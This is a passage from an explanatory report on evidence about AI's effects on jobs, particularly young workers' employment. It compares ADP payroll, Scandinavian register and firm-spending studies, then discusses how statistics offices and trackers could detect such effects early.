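Humlum and Vestergaard could extend their register data to late 2025 without a new survey, because they already know which workplaces encouraged chatbots in 2024. If hours at those workplaces fell during 2025, the two studies would differ mainly in when the decline began. If hours stayed level while the shortfall among the central bank's adopters grew from 6% to 11%, timing could no longer explain much of the disagreement.

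## Evidence from other countries: payrolls, registers and company spending

Research from other countries splits in much the same way as the two Danish studies. Economists who compare occupations tend to find that young people have fared worse in the jobs most exposed to AI, while those who compare companies tend to find that the ones using AI grow at least as fast as others.

### Young workers on American payrolls

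The best-known estimate is for the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers. They follow the firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million people full-time. They sort occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.

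Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%, so the researchers see no widespread job loss.

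The headline figure used to be 13%, then 16%, but the three numbers do not form one series.

| Payroll data up to | After removing firm-wide changes | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | – |
| June 2026 | – | 19% |

The earlier figures came from a regression that controls for anything affecting a whole firm in a given month, such as a general hiring freeze. The 19% figure is unadjusted, and the unadjusted gap grew by 4 points in eleven months.

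The stricter, firm-adjusted estimates have also become less reliable. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and in the August 2026 version the researchers filled in many of them and improved how they match titles to occupations. The simple comparison barely changed, but the firm-adjusted estimates moved more, and their precision now depends on which firms the sample includes. Before that revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had already acknowledged in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the firm-adjusted decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they thought other causes explained at least part of the earlier fall.

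The change came through hiring, as it did at the Danish firms that adopted AI early. Departures of young workers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The finding that pay barely adjusted covers only base pay, because the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are larger in the well-paid, highly exposed jobs than in others.

The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients, who are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the ADP data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a national household survey, it fell 2 points, with an interval that includes zero. The two sources give similar results in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education,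 health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Some of the difference arises because the Census Bureau changed the survey's population weights in 2024. The 19% is therefore best read as a figure for ADP's clients, with good support among white-collar employers and much less elsewhere.

### Were exposed jobs already weakening?

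Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly state records up to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in each of 22 broad occupation groups would be claiming unemployment benefits. That risk is normally 20–80% lower in AI-exposed occupations than in others. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and disappeared in some later quarters. After the launch, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off.

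They found similar timing among graduates. In more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, the classes of 2021 and 2022 got fewer first jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI than earlier classes, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. Those classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the job market was poor for graduates of all kinds.

Job advertisements began to fall at about the same time. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analysed 238 million US postings and found that those for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising interest rates. They argue that companies could hardly have reorganised around a chatbot by mid-2023, when almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service staff had already happened. OpenAI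 did not release a version of ChatGPT with data protection for businesses until August 2023.

They also point out that when workers are grouped into narrow age bands, a hiring freeze at all ages can look like a cut aimed at the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 22–25 band loses a quarter of its members because there are no new 22-year-olds, while the next band stays full because the 25-year-olds have turned 26. Postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations did fall roughly in parallel.

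Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that adjusting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates narrows the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI only from 17.9% to 17.8%. In the available estimates, exposed occupations are less sensitive to rates than others, because the most sensitive jobs are in fields such as construction. Those estimates rely on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rises affected software or consulting. But the gap remains when computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall.

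On the age band, they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where people start work at similar ages whether or not the occupation is exposed. The age-band argument explains why a hiring slowdown appears first among the young, but not what caused it.

The harder objection is that the decline began before November 2022. In a longer sample that starts in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, during the pandemic, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, and by November 2022 the two groups were roughly where they had been relative to each other in 2018–2019. A return to pre-pandemic levels does not explain the other 17 points, which came afterwards.

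Frank and colleagues' benefit records, which show flat claims after 2022, are limited evidence against this. Graduates who haven't been hired usually cannot claim, so a fall in hiring would leave claims flat. The study's interest-rate test is stronger evidence. Once the model let exposed occupations respond differently to the Federal Reserve's rate, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. But the rate and chatbot use both rose steeply in 2023, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression.

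The role of education is the least settled part of the dispute. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap in the longer sample halves, from 18% to 9%. In the sample that starts in 2021, it falls from 19% to 6% and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lies in the market for new graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI is best at the written, teachable knowledge that universities provide, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. It is hard to choose between these explanations using the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group.

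Remote work is another possible explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that it accounts for much of the link between exposure and junior hiring in online profiles and job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to the payroll records and still found a decline in exposed jobs, so the result seems to depend on the data.

Several of the researchers have ties to companies with a stake in the question. Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google. Frank has posts at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute and at the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs. ADP supports that lab and is allowed to review the payroll paper, but only to prevent the release of confidential data. The researchers' views have not changed much. Curto Millet told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that the idea of a "jobs apocalypse" is "not well supported in evidence".

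Other researchers have found the same pattern among young workers but have not established its cause. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment fell among young Americans in exposed occupations but not among older ones, again because employers hired less. In the United Kingdom, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that employment fell most in entry-level jobs and hardly at all in senior ones. Joyce (2026), chief economist of the Swedish employers' organisation Almega, reviewed much of this work.

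### Sweden and Finland

Sweden's central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used that gap to separate the effects of the two events. In 4.6 million job advertisements, postings for the most exposed quarter of occupations fell about 12% relative to the others after the rate rise. They fell perhaps another 6% after ChatGPT, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. More of the fall came after ChatGPT, however, when the researchers replaced their own exposure index with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings.

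They then used monthly registers that cover every employee in the country, much like the Danish ones. They compared exposed and less exposed jobs at the same employer in the same month, which cancels out any downturn that hits the whole employer.

| Age | Employment in the most exposed jobs, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | 5.5% lower |
| 26–30 | 4.9% lower |
| Over 50 | 1.3% higher |

Nearly all of the fall among the youngest came in 2024 and 2025, and the average for the whole period after ChatGPT is only about 1%. Exposed and other jobs already differed by roughly that much before ChatGPT, so the average proves little. The faster fall later on is more persuasive. Before ChatGPT, young people's exposed jobs had been gaining slightly, so projecting the old trend forward would make the fall larger. However, Swedish law protects long-serving staff, so an employer that needs to save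 money for any reason has grounds to spare older workers. The registers also don't record which employers use AI.

The results for Finland are different. Joyce reports that Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no significant difference in employment or pay between exposed and other occupations in 2023 and 2024, and no sign that AI was pushing young people out. Lodefalk and colleagues note that this null result holds even in comparisons within the same employer. Joyce suggests that strong job protection may soften the effect, but Sweden also protects jobs. Timing may matter more, since Swedish data that stopped at the end of 2023 would have shown almost no effect.

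Joyce also looked at output. In Sweden's information and communication industry, where 88% of firms used AI in 2025, production rose 20% between 2022 and 2025 while employment rose 1%. Some of the rise in production was recovery from a weak spell, but the figures illustrate how an industry can stop hiring without shrinking.

### What people use AI for

Records of chatbot conversations show what people ask AI to do, which differs a lot from what exposure ratings suggest it could do. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, built an index of "observed exposure" from use of the company's chatbot, Claude. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports their finding that AI could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but only 33% showed meaningful use.

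Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined ADP payroll records with Anthropic's usage data, which separate conversations in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it together. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. For each standard deviation increase in this measure of handing over, employment growth was about 10% weaker among 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4% weaker among those aged 26 to 30, and almost unchanged among the over-50s. In occupations where people mostly work with Claude, young workers' employment did not fall, and employment rose about 2% among workers in their forties.

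This is the most direct evidence the payroll study has on how AI might be causing the gap. The effects of interest rates would not obviously differ between occupations according to how people use a chatbot. But the data cover only Claude's users, Claude itself classifies the data, and Anthropic decides what to publish. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable its product appears and in how the public feels about it. These interests conflict, so it is hard to tell which way any bias would run.

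Freelance markets also show changes in individual tasks, which employment registers don't record. Joyce describes several studies of websites where clients hire freelancers by the job. In one, translators lost work and income after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained both. In another, demand fell 7% for skills that AI can replace and held steady for skills that it complements, and clients asked for fewer junior freelancers. Clients on these sites have no employment contracts to end, so changes should show up there sooner.

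### Companies that adopt AI

Neither exposure measures nor chatbot records identify which employers use AI, so researchers have tried several substitutes. One is to survey firms, but the results differ as widely as those of the surveys described earlier. The Census Bureau found that 18% of US firms were using AI around the end of 2025, while Yotzov and colleagues (2026) found a share of about 69% in a survey of senior executives in four countries.

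Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used job advertisements to identify adopters, counting US firms that advertised for staff to work on generative AI. From 2023, junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms. The fall was mostly in occupations exposed to AI and mostly due to weaker hiring. Frank and colleagues object that junior employment in the same data had already begun to fall behind senior employment in mid-2022.

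Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, extended the approach to 41 countries, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records. They compared foreign affiliates of companies that adopt AI with similar affiliates of other companies. This design is useful because a subsidiary in Portugal, for example, may adopt AI because its parent company did, not because of changes in its own orders. The comparison would still be distorted if a parent were expanding everywhere or used AI without advertising for AI skills.

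Junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce at these affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew. If an office with 30 juniors and 70 seniors hires ten more seniors, the junior share drops from 30% to about 27% even though no junior job has gone. A falling junior share is therefore easy to misread as layoffs. The two economists also found signs of modest growth in total employment. Chandar also worked on the ADP study, so the milder result here does not come from a rival group of researchers.

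In the European study discussed earlier, Aldasoro and colleagues found 4% higher productivity and no short-run job losses at firms that adopted AI. Because successful firms may be the ones that buy AI, they assigned each EU firm the adoption rate of comparable US firms. A Dutch manufacturer's prospects cannot have influenced what manufacturers in Ohio bought. Workers at adopting firms also earned more. The productivity gains went mostly to medium-sized and large firms, and the researchers attribute them to more capital per worker. The method fails if a worldwide boom in some product encouraged firms in both the EU and the US to buy AI and keep their staff. The results are also weak evidence about the long run.

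The European Central Bank surveyed about 5,000 firms in 2025. As Cyprus Mail reports, its economists Laura Lebastard and David Sondermann found no significant difference in hiring or job losses between firms that use AI and firms that don't. Intensive users were about 4% more likely to take on staff. But the 15% of AI-using firms that gave lower labour costs as one of their reasons for using it tended to hire less and lay off more. This links the outcome to what the firm wanted from AI, but a firm that needs to save money would probably have cut jobs anyway, and the survey can't show what it would have done without AI.

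Kharazian and colleagues measure AI use from company payments instead of surveys. Two of the three economists work at Ramp, which sells corporate cards and software for managing company spending, and the third works at Revelio Labs, which compiles staff numbers from online profiles. They matched Ramp's records for 21,559 US firms to Revelio's staff numbers. They count a firm as an adopter once it spends at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

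| | Lighter spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Average staff before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| Change in staff over two years | none detectable | +10% |
| Change in entry-level staff | none detectable | +12% |

For a firm of 27 people, a 10% gain is fewer than three extra staff. The gain is statistically clear only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. Heavy spenders had also diverged from their comparison group in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, so the two groups' trends already differed somewhat.

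The definition of heavy spending also introduces a small bias. It divides a firm's AI bill for the first three months after adoption by its staff count before adoption, so a firm that is hiring quickly buys more subscriptions and looks like a heavier spender. Staff numbers were only about 2% higher after three months, so this probably explains little of the result. Ramp benefits when companies spend more through its cards. The paper ends by advising young people to choose an employer that uses AI, but a few thousand of Ramp's own customers are limited evidence for such broad advice.

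### Why adopters grow while young people lose ground

In Kharazian and colleagues' data, adopters already differed from other firms before they adopted AI. The median adopter's staff grew 6% in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Venture capital funds had invested in 34% of the adopters and 9.5% of the others. A start-up that has just raised money may hire people and buy software at the same time without either causing the other.

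AI can appear to create or reduce jobs depending on the comparison. Suppose a firm's staff grew 8% a year before it adopted AI and 5% a year afterwards, while a firm without AI grew 2% a year throughout. After adoption, the first firm grows 3 percentage points faster than the second, so AI appears to create jobs. But it also grows 3 points slower than it did before, so AI appears to reduce jobs under the comparison used in the Danmarks Nationalbank study, which measures firms against their own past.

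Kharazian and colleagues handle this by comparing early adopters with firms that adopted later, whose earlier growth was much closer to theirs. Their estimate for heavy spenders is higher, at about 13%, when the comparison is with firms that never adopted. The timing of adoption could still affect the results, since a large new contract could lead a firm both to buy AI and to hire.

Adopters could also grow while opportunities for the young shrink because they take customers from other firms, even without selection. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 jobs, 400 of them at firms that use AI. Those firms win customers from their rivals and add 5% to their staff, while the rivals cut 10%. The adopters gain 20 jobs and the rivals lose 60, so the occupation shrinks by 4%. A comparison of firms would correctly show employment growth 15 percentage points higher at AI users, and a comparison of occupations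 would correctly show jobs disappearing.

None of the non-Danish data can show well whether young workers' jobs declined more at employers that use AI. ADP does not identify its clients, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell which of them use AI. Lodefalk and colleagues have data on every employee in Sweden but not on AI adoption, and Kharazian and colleagues have adoption data only for Ramp's customers. Frank and colleagues conclude that choosing between the explanations requires records that link workers to firms and to those firms' actual use of AI. Denmark has such records, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career jobs there declined no more steeply up to 2024 at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

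## Measuring an effect before aggregate statistics show it

Governments without records like Denmark's rely on national employment figures. They could learn of an effect years after it began, because the firms where it starts employ only a small part of the workforce.

### How a national total hides a large effect

Suppose the adopters that are shrinking employ 5% of all workers and end up 15% below their expected path, as the smaller Danish adopters did. National employment then falls short by at most

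0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%.

If two-thirds of the people affected find jobs elsewhere, the shortfall is 0.25%. It could exceed 0.75% only if adopters also took customers from other firms, which would then need fewer staff.

Total employment commonly changes by 1–2% in a year for reasons unrelated to AI, while the 0.75% effect would build up over about three years. In the United States, which has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, that effect would amount to 1.2 million jobs, or about 33,000 a month. According to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), US employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000. That revision averages 42,000 jobs a month, which is larger than the monthly effect would be.

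Aggregate statistics dilute losses among young workers in the same way. In the payroll sample behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022, and the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38%. If young people are spread across occupations like everyone else, about 2.8% of workers are both young and in the most exposed jobs. Since November 2022, employment in this group has shrunk by 3.8% a year, while young people's employment in the least exposed jobs has grown by 2.0% a year. A gap of 5.8 points in 2.8% of the workforce reduces total employment by only 0.16% a year.

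### Hiring moves before headcount and pay

Hiring changes first because employers can adjust it immediately. Suppose a firm of 500 people normally replaces ten leavers a month and starts replacing only eight. Hiring falls by 20% in the first month, while headcount falls by 0.4% and takes a year to fall by about 5%. Pay rates may not change at all.

Hiring is also erratic, especially at small firms. A firm of 20 that takes on four people a year has no hires in most months, and cutting its hiring by a fifth would mean less than one fewer hire a year. Researchers therefore have to pool data from many firms over longer periods. In their June slides, Bonin and colleagues counted hires and departures by quarter, although their employment data were monthly.

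New recruits tend to be young, so when hiring in exposed occupations falls, the number of young workers there should soon fall too. Researchers need to track that number as well as young workers' share of employment, since *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* found that the junior share fell mainly because firms employed more senior staff.

Graduates' first jobs are another early indicator. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates from the fields of study most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates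 or to young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but are not searching for one added nearly 2 points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

These results are less contradictory than they look. A marketing graduate who takes a job in a café doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but she earns less than she would in marketing. If many graduates do the same, first-job pay can fall while unemployment stays flat, so the unemployment rate alone would miss the effect. Neither measure establishes that AI is the cause, because a general slump in graduate hiring would have the same effect.

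Tasks can change before hiring does, as they did for the Danish workers who were checking chatbot output while their pay and hours stayed the same. But existing data on tasks are poor. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that the O*NET database averages only 71 observations per occupation and that some of its data date from 2006. Job advertisements are more current, but in one 2024 analysis 18–22% of online listings were for jobs the company never intended to fill. If advertisements change but hires in payroll records do not, the advertisements are probably misleading.

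### Recording when use began and how much there is

Researchers need to know when each firm and worker started using AI, and how much they use it. Suppose 24 firms of equal size adopt AI, one each month for two years, and each cuts its staff by 6% in its first month. Their combined employment falls steadily by about 0.25% a month, which looks like a slow trend that could have many causes. If researchers line the firms up by starting date instead, they see a 6% drop in the month of adoption.

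Errors in the dates blur that step. If employment starts to fall before the recorded date, the date may be wrong, the firm may already have been shrinking, or its managers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) follows both exposure and adoption partly because firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI. It would help to record both when each firm's management decided on AI and when its staff first used it.

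The survey question also has to stay the same, as it has in Denmark since 2022. The US Census Bureau changed the question in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers firms every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share was 17–20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Some of that rise is real, but a firm that used AI only in its accounts department could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. A change of wording causes a jump in a single survey round, and asking half the firms the old question for one more round would measure the size of that jump.

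A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much AI a firm uses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper based on extra questions in the same survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The 32% includes every employee of a firm that uses AI, even if only one department uses it.

### Linking AI use to registers

An AI company's usage logs, or a firm's spending on AI, can supply the dates and amounts of use that surveys lack. These records are sensitive, but researchers don't need the content of users' conversations. An AI company could send the national statistics office each business customer's registration number and monthly number of active users. The office would replace the registration number with a code and join the figures to the payroll register. Researchers would work on the office's server, and its staff would check that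 results didn't identify any person or firm before releasing them.

Several US proposals take a similar approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* recommends that the Labor Department make agreements with firms such as ADP, LinkedIn and Indeed so that researchers can link pay and hiring data to AI usage statistics. In August 2026, Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reported that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies. Keith Sonderling of the Labor Department argued that these companies and the large Fortune 500 firms have the data. But the Danish shortfall came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, so data from very large employers would not have shown it.

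A study that relies on one AI company's logs will count people who use only another company's product as non-users. Researchers can detect this error by adding a second company's logs. If many supposed non-users turn out to be users and the estimated effect grows, the first set of logs was too narrow.

Privacy rules can also distort results. Statistics offices often withhold figures based on a handful of people, so a published table would leave out junior staff at small firms. Researchers can still include these firms in their analysis, because an estimate that pools several hundred of them doesn't reveal anyone's identity.

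### Finding a comparison group when most firms use AI

Bonin and colleagues consider the firms still without AI in 2025 too unusual to serve as a comparison group. If researchers use them anyway, the problem should show up as a difference in growth rates between firms with and without AI in the years before AI.

One alternative is to compare heavy users with light users. Suppose employment falls by 0.3% for each extra percentage point of working time that staff spend with AI. Employment at a firm where staff spend 10% of their time with AI would then be 2.4% lower than at a firm where they spend 2%. This comparison estimates the effect of using more AI, but once every firm uses some, estimating the effect of using any at all requires extrapolation. Heavy users may also differ from light users in other ways. If firms' AI use in 2026 is associated with their growth in 2019, the comparison partly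 reflects those differences.

Staggered roll-outs offer another comparison. If a company gives AI to its Aarhus office a year before its Odense office, Odense serves as a comparison group for that year. In this invented example, AI lowers employment by 3 points a year from the day an office starts using it.

| Change in staff during the year, in points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aarhus, starts in January 2024 | −3 | −3 |
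| Odense, starts in January 2025 | 0 | −3 |

The 2024 comparison gives the right answer, −3%. In 2025 both offices shrink equally, so comparing Odense with Aarhus gives zero. A standard regression with fixed effects for each office and each year mixes the two comparisons and gives −1.5%, although the offices using AI averaged 4% below their path over the two years. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each office only with offices that have not yet started using AI. If that changes the estimate a lot, the original regression was using earlier adopters as a comparison group.

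Randomising access is the best way to deal with the problem that firms and workers choose whether to use AI. A company with licences for only half its teams can assign them by lottery, as in the experiment by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues with Microsoft Copilot. The main difficulty is that people without a licence can use their own chatbot, which shrinks the difference between the groups, as chatbot use without employer encouragement did in Denmark. The company can detect this with usage logs or a short survey of both groups.

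Colleagues also share work and tools, so it is safer to randomise access to AI by team than by individual. Staff may refuse to work without AI for a year, just as many of METR's programmers refused to do single tasks without it. Companies could instead randomise access to a more capable system and measure the effect of the improvement. But researchers can learn little about jobs at competitors from an experiment inside one company.

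### Deciding in advance what counts as a signal

Before looking at the results, researchers should decide how large an effect would matter and check that their data could detect it. For a comparison of two groups of firms, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where σ is the standard deviation of employment changes across firms, n₁ is the number of adopters and n₀ the number of non-adopters. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 95% confidence level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. The table assumes that σ is 25 percentage points, which is plausible for small firms over two years.

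| Adopters | Non-adopters | Smallest effect likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,600 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 1,800 | 200 | 5.2% |
| 1,500 | 6,000 | 2.0% |

The first three rows all have 2,000 firms. Once 90% of them use AI, the study becomes much less sensitive, even if the remaining non-users are still a fair comparison group.

If workers save 3% of their hours and employers turn two-thirds of that saving into unfilled posts, the effect to look for is 2%. A study would need about 7,500 firms to detect it, nearly twice as many as Statistics Denmark surveys each year. Researchers who make this calculation in advance would know that a smaller study could miss the effect.

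The threshold also determines how to report the result. A confidence interval that includes both zero and a 2% fall is inconclusive, and reporting it as "no effect" is a mistake. Readers can spot this by checking whether the interval extends past the threshold.

Dashboards that update every month raise the risk of false alarms. If the true effect is zero and someone tests for it at the 5% level in 12 independent months, the chance of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Employment data overlap a lot from month to month, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%. Testing several age groups and occupations raises the risk further. Setting a stricter significance level for each test reduces it, as does requiring a change to last several months, since false alarms usually disappear in later months.

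### What US official statistics can detect

The United States has many official sources on employment, but none combines AI use with workers' outcomes. The table draws on Beech's review.

| Source | How quickly it appears | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (households) | Monthly | Unemployment and employment by age and broad occupation | Narrow occupations, employers' AI use |
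| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly | Job losses among people who claim | Freelancers, new graduates, people who don't claim |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Monthly | Hires and departures by industry | Occupations |
| Linked employer–household records | After 4–6 months | One person's earnings and employers over time | Occupations, AI use |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | Share of firms that use AI | What happens to those firms' workers |
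| Tax records | After a year or more | Freelancers' income | Anything recent |

The Census Bureau runs both the business survey and the linked employer–household records, but Beech notes that it has not joined the survey's answers about AI to the workers' records. Joining them would give the United States data close to Denmark's. The joined data would still lack occupations, though a growing number of states have started to collect job titles and hours in their wage records.

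From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses extra questions about how they use AI, and it published the answers in its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). In September 2026 it asked for public comment on further questions about AI's economic effects, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

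It also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which could help date decisions made before adoption. These forecasts have become more accurate. In late 2023, firms' expectations implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and about 21% did so by the second quarter of 2026.

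Other proposals would survey workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three monthly questions on AI use to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. The answers would show which workers use AI and whether their employment changes, though few respondents would fall into any narrow group, such as 23-year-old accountants. The foundation also wants to add questions to a long-running survey of young people that recruits a new group in 2027. That could reveal effects on careers, but it would take years and cover only one generation.

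In a letter published by Sen. Todd Young's office, senators similarly urged the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to add questions about AI and tasks and to link data between agencies. Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection* reports that a House committee approved the AWARE Act, which would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to compile figures on AI adoption. The Labor Department has announced an AI Workforce Research Hub, which is to publish regular analyses of adoption, job losses and pay.

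The quality of existing surveys matters as much as adding new questions. Axios reports that falling response rates have made the bureau's employment figures less precise. HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI’s impact* (2025) reports that 40 economists asked the labour secretary for better data on AI and jobs in a September 2025 letter, a month after President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner following weak employment reports.

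### Asking employers to report AI job losses

Another proposal is to ask employers directly. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Three House members introduced a version in June 2026 (Rep. Steven Horsford's office, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). According to CIO Dive, the Senate draft would require public companies and federal agencies to report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The reports would cover layoffs, hires, retraining and unfilled posts "substantially" due to AI (Chicago Policy Review, *Is AI Killing Jobs?*).

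These reports would arrive sooner than the linked employment records and would pick up large layoffs that companies attribute to AI. They would be much worse at finding the pattern in the Danish central bank's data, because few firms with under 100 staff are publicly listed and a job that a manager decides never to open may not count as unfilled.

Employers also can't know how many people they would have hired without AI, and they have reasons to misstate it. Blaming AI for layoffs may sound better to investors than blaming weak sales, while a company worried about regulation might prefer not to mention AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' stated reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, which is a reason to treat such reports cautiously. Researchers could check each company's reports against its payroll records.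 If reported AI layoffs rise while total departures stay the same, the company is probably relabelling ordinary layoffs.

### The academic trackers

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses the Current Population Survey to track how the mix of occupations has changed since November 2022. The Lab's first report covered 33 months and found a broadly stable labour market, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. An update on 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

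The tracker could detect the automation of whole occupations across the economy, but it would probably miss an effect on the Danish scale. If adopters employ 5% of workers, 22% of their jobs are in exposed occupations and a quarter of those jobs disappear, the occupational mix shifts by less than 0.3 percentage points. The tracker also can't detect a firm replacing junior accountants with senior ones, since both are accountants.

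Stanford's Canaries Dashboard, which updates the ADP payroll study every month, can detect changes of that kind because it separates workers by age and by more than 730 occupations. But it covers only the 25,000 or so firms that stay in the data for five years, which leaves out new companies, including any that have used AI to stay small from the start. Like the study, it doesn't identify which firms use AI. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1% in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed. Interest rates or changes in public spending could explain a gap that small.

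The lab's separate Transformation Tracker is designed to detect whether AI is causing explosive economic growth, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular group of workers is losing jobs. In May 2026, seven of its 12 indicators gave no evidence of explosive growth, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. One of those two, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, was rising long before ChatGPT.

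In June 2026, California's employment department and the California Policy Lab, a University of California research centre, launched a tracker that sorts new unemployment claims by the claimant's exposure to AI. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among college graduates in exposed jobs, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in the technology industry.

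The number of unemployment claims that California's tracker counts as highly exposed to AI depends on how exposure is defined. In the September update, the three-month average was about 49,900 when the researchers defined exposure by what AI could do in each job, and 65,300 when they defined it by what people have been observed doing with AI. Both had fallen since the previous update. TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge* adds that the tracker misses people who don't claim or who quickly find other work. It is better suited to detecting a wave of layoffs than a fall in graduate hiring.
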